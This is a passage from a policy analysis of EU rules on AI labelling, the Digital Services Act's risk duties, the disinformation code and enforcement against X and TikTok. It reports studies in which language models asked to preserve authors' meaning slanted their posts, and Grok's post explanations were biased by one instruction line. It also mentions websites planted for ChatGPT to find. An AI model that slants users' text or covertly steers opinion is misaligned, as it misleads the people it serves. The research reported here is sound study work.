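*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, published by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues in 2025, reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some saw a label attributing it to an expert AI model, others saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. The messages shifted views by almost 10 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten of the participants who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much people changed their minds, how accurate they found the message or whether they would share it. Calling the model an "expert" may have made the message more credible than a plain "AI" icon would have.

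Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky found something similar for video in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026). In three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants, people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral transgression. Some first read a warning that the video was fake. Most of those warned still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, including people who said they believed the warning. The researchers could not rule out that their framing of the task contributed to this.

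One defence of Article 50 is that labels are not meant to make content less persuasive. Bontcheva and colleagues describe the label as information about where content comes from, not about whether to trust it. By that standard, the labels in Gallegos's experiment worked, because people believed them. But the Commission also counts reducing deception and manipulation among the aims of Article 50, and the two studies give reason to doubt that labels achieve that aim.

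Labels may also change how people judge unlabelled content. In a 2020 study of 5,271 people, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that putting fact-checkers' warnings on some false news headlines made false headlines without warnings seem more accurate, which they called the "implied truth effect". If AI labels work the same way, labelling some deepfakes could make unlabelled ones more credible, but this is an extrapolation because an AI label does not mean that content is false. In another experiment with 1,568 people, the effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified. This suggests that it could help to mark genuine recordings as well as fakes, but the Commission does not require providers to record the full history of a piece of content.

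### Who bears the cost of labelling?

A fraudster will not add a visible label, so that duty falls mainly on people who were not trying to deceive anyone. Machine-readable marking partly solves this problem because it does not depend on the user's honesty. If the fraudster uses a mainstream generator, it will add a watermark to his video, but he can still look for a tool that doesn't. Article 50 covers open-source AI systems but not developers who release only a model, although the Commission encourages those developers to build in marking.

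Labels can also make people distrust honest work. In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi reported two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". Participants reacted this way because they assumed AI had written the whole piece without supervision.

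The exemptions remove much of this burden. Private users, editors who check their texts and photographers who make routine corrections need no label, and evident satire needs only a discreet one. The lighter rule is less helpful to a satirist whose joke depends on briefly fooling the audience, or to a documentary maker who recreates a real event with AI, because the informative side of the work counts for more. Altay and Gilardi's explanation suggests that a label specifying what AI did would be a simple improvement for them. The code makes that detail optional for visual labels, so a film with one altered face can carry the same two-letter label as a film made entirely by AI.

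## Platform risk duties, the disinformation code and the free speech dispute

The DSA defines illegal content by reference to other EU and national laws, such as those on fraud, defamation and hate speech, so a false claim about a bank or a candidate is lawful unless one of those laws prohibits it. Very large services must still assess and reduce the risks that their own design creates, and a recital asks them to pay particular attention to misleading content, including disinformation. A company can therefore be fined for how it handles lawful posts.

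### ChatGPT and the yearly risk cycle

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category that had contained only Google Search and Bing. It was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. PPC Land (2026) notes that the Commission publishes such figures without endorsing how companies calculate them.

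The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT can search the web but often answers without doing so, and the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls it a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million users are only the part of ChatGPT's audience that uses its search function.

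The extra duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company. For OpenAI, the Commission gave the date as "by January 2027" and PPC Land gave it as the end of December 2026, so in early December the company still had a few weeks before the duties applied.

By then it must have completed its first risk assessment under Article 34. It must repeat the exercise every year, and also before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. The article lists four groups of risk:

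- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and media pluralism;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects on public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being, and in relation to gender-based violence.

ChatGPT might create election risks by giving the wrong voting date, describing one party's programme more warmly than another's, or relying on websites that someone planted for it to find. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the assessment to cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, and whether its answers take readers away from news publishers. They add that OpenAI will have to account for its advertising system, since ads arrived in ChatGPT in Europe this summer. All this is harder to check in a chatbot than in a social network's feed, because each answer is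 private and the same question can produce different answers.

It is unsettled whether the assessment must cover conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which Article 34 would cover. They also mention a precedent for the narrower reading, since the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging. This matters for epistemic harm because, under the narrower reading, the assessment would not have to cover a chatbot talking a user into a conspiracy theory over several weeks unless it searched the web.

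Once a company has identified its risks, Article 35 requires it to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. Examples in the article include changing the design of a service, testing its algorithms and adjusting its advertising. Another is marking deepfakes prominently and giving users an easy way to flag them. Because companies can choose among these measures, a social network that leaves a deepfake unlabelled has not automatically broken the law, but it has to show that its other measures deal with the risk.

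An independent auditor then checks the company's compliance at least once a year, at the company's expense. The company must publish its risk assessment and the audit report within three months of receiving the audit report. The first services designated had to assess their risks in August 2023 but did not publish the results until November 2024. On the same schedule, ChatGPT's first assessment would appear in the spring of 2028.

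Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request a service's internal data to study systemic risks, and other researchers may collect whatever is publicly accessible on the service. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. Access to public data will be less useful for studying a chatbot, which shows its answers only to the person who asked. Vetting has started slowly. PPC Land reports that Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and that the applicants withdrew six of them.

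If the Commission suspects a breach, it can demand information, open formal proceedings and issue preliminary findings, to which the company may reply. The case ends when the Commission accepts binding commitments, drops it or adopts a decision, which can impose a fine. The law sets no deadline for any of these steps.

### The ban on deceptive interfaces

Article 25 is the DSA's nearest equivalent to the ban on manipulation in Article 5 of the AI Act. It forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Article 25 is much easier to apply than Article 5 because an authority does not have to prove significant harm.

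The DSA's ban on manipulative design is narrower in scope, though. It covers the interface (buttons, badges, menus, defaults), not what users post. It does not apply to practices already covered by the EU's consumer law on unfair commercial practices or its data protection law. It also binds only online platforms, and the Commission has classified ChatGPT as a search engine. The most widely used chatbot in Europe is therefore subject to the DSA's heaviest risk duties but, as the text is written, not to this ban.

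### When AI edits and explains other people's posts

Some AI features on social networks polish a user's post before publication or explain someone else's, without creating deepfakes or holding conversations. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), first released in May, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues tested whether such features could shift beliefs across a whole network.

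In one study, researchers gave nine language models human-written texts on 13 contested topics and asked them to draft or improve social media posts, explicitly telling them to preserve the author's meaning. Software then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The models shifted the texts in consistent directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism. A few combinations of model and topic showed no significant shift.

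The researchers next modelled what happens when people read each other's edited posts. In the model, each person repeatedly averages their own initial opinion, which has a weight λ (their stubbornness), with the opinions they see around them. The AI keeps a share m of each opinion and pulls the rest towards its own neutral point. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced, the long-run shift in average opinion equals the AI's one-off bias multiplied by

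(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

If average opinion starts at 0.40, the AI's neutral point is 0.60, and the AI moves each post a tenth of the way toward that point (m = 0.9), a single round of editing shifts the average by 0.02. With λ at 0.3, the multiplier is about 1.9, so the average settles near 0.44. The edits add up because people respond to posts the AI has shifted, and the AI then edits their responses too. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 accounts, with 60% of users adopting the tool, the total shift was up to 8.9 times the effect of a single round of editing.

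For their last test, they reproduced "Explain this post", a feature of the social network X that uses the chatbot Grok. They ran it on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. When a post supported abortion rights, 35% of Grok's statements backed the post and 10% opposed it. When a post opposed abortion rights, most of the statements backed the post and 4% opposed it. The researchers traced the imbalance to one line in the published instructions, where X asks Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives". Without that line, the bias was no longer statistically significant.

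The audit is good evidence that a platform can bias such a feature with a single sentence. The claim about collective opinion is weaker, because it comes from a simulation and nobody measured whether real users changed their minds. The Grok test covers only one topic and uses posts from 2016.

Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that EU law leaves a "severe accountability gap", but part of their argument doesn't hold. The AI Act, which they describe as not yet in force, entered into force in 2024, and its labelling duties have applied since August. Biased output can also count as a systemic risk under the DSA, which they doubt because disinformation has to be false or misleading. Article 34 covers any foreseeable negative effect on civic discourse or elections, whether or not the content is false, and it requires companies to assess a risk before anyone has proved that it caused harm. The Commission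 already treats AI features as part of a platform's risks. In January 2026, it opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems.

They do not discuss the two bans on manipulation, but neither would help much. A slightly slanted edit does not cause the significant harm that Article 5 of the AI Act requires. Article 25 of the DSA is about interfaces, so applying it to the wording of an AI's explanation would be a stretch. There is therefore a gap, though it is smaller than they suggest. X and LinkedIn probably have to assess whether their AI tools slant public debate, but no rule specifies how much slant is allowed.

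### The disinformation code

The disinformation code was meant to add detail to such general duties. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla were among the first to sign it in 2018, when it was purely self-regulatory and each company reported on itself in its own way. The Commission criticised the lack of common definitions and measurements. In June 2022, 34 signatories, including platforms, advertisers, fact-checkers and civil society groups, adopted a much longer version with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures.

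Signatories choose which commitments to accept. The main ones are to stop disinformation from earning advertising money, label political advertising, act against fake accounts and coordinated manipulation, support fact-checkers, and give researchers data. Under the commitment on AI, signatories that spread AI-generated content agree to take account of the AI Act's transparency duties and its list of banned manipulative practices.

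In February 2025 the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, recognised the code as a code of conduct under Article 45 of the DSA, effective 1 July 2025. Yearly audits of very large services now also cover whether the services keep their commitments under the code. Declining to join is not an infringement, but a recital of the DSA allows the Commission to consider an unexplained refusal when deciding whether a company has broken its risk duties.

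Twitter, now X, left the code in May 2023. Other large companies stayed but reduced their commitments shortly before the code gained its new status. Democracy Reporting International compared their old and new subscriptions in early 2025 and found that the platforms had dropped nearly a third of the measures they had accepted in 2022. Tsirtsis and colleagues quote its finding that every platform had withdrawn from Commitment 27, which covers funding and working with an independent body to give researchers access to data. They add that Google and Microsoft rejected the fact-checking commitments and that Meta and TikTok threatened to follow.

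The timing shows a weakness in the design. Auditors check a company only against the commitments it still has, so before an audit it can drop any it expects to fail. The DSA's own duties partly make up for this. For example, they give vetted researchers a legal right to data whether or not a platform accepts Commitment 27. But no article of the DSA requires a platform to pay for fact-checking or display it.

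### The cases against X and TikTok

The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, in the first decision of its kind under the DSA. It found that X's blue checkmark was deceptive, that X's public archive of advertisements was inadequate, and that X obstructed researchers' access to public data. The checkmark appeared to show that an account was verified, but anyone could buy one without X confirming who they were, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains.

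None of these findings concerned what anyone had posted. The checkmark is relevant to epistemic harm, though, because readers use such badges to judge whether a source is who it claims to be.

X challenged the decision before the EU's General Court in February 2026. In July the Commission accepted X's plan for fixing its advertising archive and researchers' access, and gave the company six months to carry it out. MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026) reported that the Board for Digital Services had found the plan inadequate overall. An independent auditor is to check the results, according to The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). On the checkmark, *EU Proceedings Against X*, a note by the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, says only that X reportedly submitted proposals on time. The original case also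 covered illegal content and the manipulation of information on X, but the European Commission's list of enforcement actions showed no decision on that part by 24 July 2026.

The TikTok case is more directly about manipulation. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, an independent candidate, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election after a campaign that relied heavily on TikTok. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the vote in December, and the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok on 17 December. According to SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024), the proceedings concern whether TikTok guarded its recommender system against coordinated or automated manipulation and how it handled political advertising.

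TikTok stated that a network of 27,217 accounts, run through a seller of fake engagement, had tried to promote Georgescu and the AUR party with mass comments in December 2024, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). That activity came after the first round of the election, so it cannot explain Georgescu's win in that round.

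Almost two years later, the case is still open. A Commission spokesman said on 8 October 2026 that the Commission was requesting large amounts of information from TikTok and that other European elections could provide further evidence, as reported in DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). Since opening the case, the Commission has sent TikTok five sets of preliminary findings on other matters but has published none on elections. The latest findings, in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, concern "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness and body image.

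### Do the risk duties chill lawful speech?

Critics of the DSA argue that its terms are so open-ended that platforms will delete too much. They say nobody can tell exactly when a lawful post harms "civic discourse", and a platform that guesses wrong risks a very large fine, while it loses almost nothing by deleting a doubtful post.

The Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives made this case in *The Foreign Censorship Threat*, a July 2025 staff report. It argued that the law also restricts Americans' speech, because platforms prefer to apply one set of rules worldwide. Its evidence included an exercise from a Commission workshop for platforms in May 2025, which classed the phrase "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech in a scenario about anti-Muslim posts. The exercise is not legally binding, but it suggests that officials can define illegal speech more broadly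 than many lawyers would.

Free-expression groups that broadly support the DSA have also objected to how Thierry Breton, then the responsible commissioner, invoked it. In October 2023 he sent platforms public letters about posts on the war between Israel and Hamas, and ARTICLE 19, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other organisations complained that he treated disinformation as if it were illegal content. In August 2024 Breton wrote to Elon Musk, X's owner, shortly before Musk's live interview with Donald Trump, to remind him of X's duties under the DSA. The Commission then said that Breton had not agreed the letter's timing or wording with its president.

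The Commission's defence starts with Article 34, which names freedom of expression among the rights that a company's service may endanger, so companies must also assess the risk of deleting too much. Article 35 requires them to consider fundamental rights when they choose their measures, and another article forbids any general obligation to monitor what users post. Users can contest a deletion through the platform, before an independent dispute body or in court. Companies can ask the EU courts to annul a Commission decision, as X has done.

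In reply to the committee, the Commission said that platforms take more than 99% of moderation decisions on their own initiative, under their own terms of service. This answers the charge that officials order deletions, but not the charge that fear of fines shapes those terms. The committee's second report, of February 2026, has better evidence for the second charge. It cites internal TikTok documents that linked a 2024 revision of the company's worldwide content rules to compliance with the DSA. If the committee reads them correctly, the documents show that fear of fines shaped the rules at one company, but not how many lawful posts it removed as a result.

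A 2024 study by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, examined comments that had disappeared from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden. Lawyers who assessed them for the study found that between 87.5% and 99.7% were lawful, depending on the country and platform. However, the researchers collected the comments in the summer of 2023, before the DSA's risk duties applied to either service. They also could not tell whether the platform, the page owner or the commenter had deleted each one. The study is strong evidence that much lawful speech disappears from these services, but not that the DSA is the cause.

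A better test would compare how platforms treated similar posts inside and outside the EU, before and after August 2023. The DSA requires platforms to send the reasons for their moderation decisions to a public database. This should help, but the database does not include the deleted posts, so outsiders cannot judge whether they were lawful. Until someone runs that comparison, the claim that the DSA causes widespread over-removal is plausible but unproven.

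Others think the law is doing too little. In September 2026 Nathalie Loiseau, who chairs the European Parliament's special committee on protecting democracy, urged the Commission to publish the results of its investigations into platforms, according to Digi24's *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor* (2026). By the end of August the Commission had fined only three companies under the DSA, including the shopping sites Temu and AliExpress.

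DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (2024) describes an open letter from 21 Romanian civil society organisations. The letter faulted the Commission and the national regulator for their passivity during the election, and criticised other Romanian authorities for restricting online speech haphazardly and without regard to the DSA. The two complaints are compatible. A formal decision has to give reasons and a court can annul it, but it takes years, and that delay makes it more tempting to use faster informal measures, such as a commissioner's letter or an improvised takedown request.
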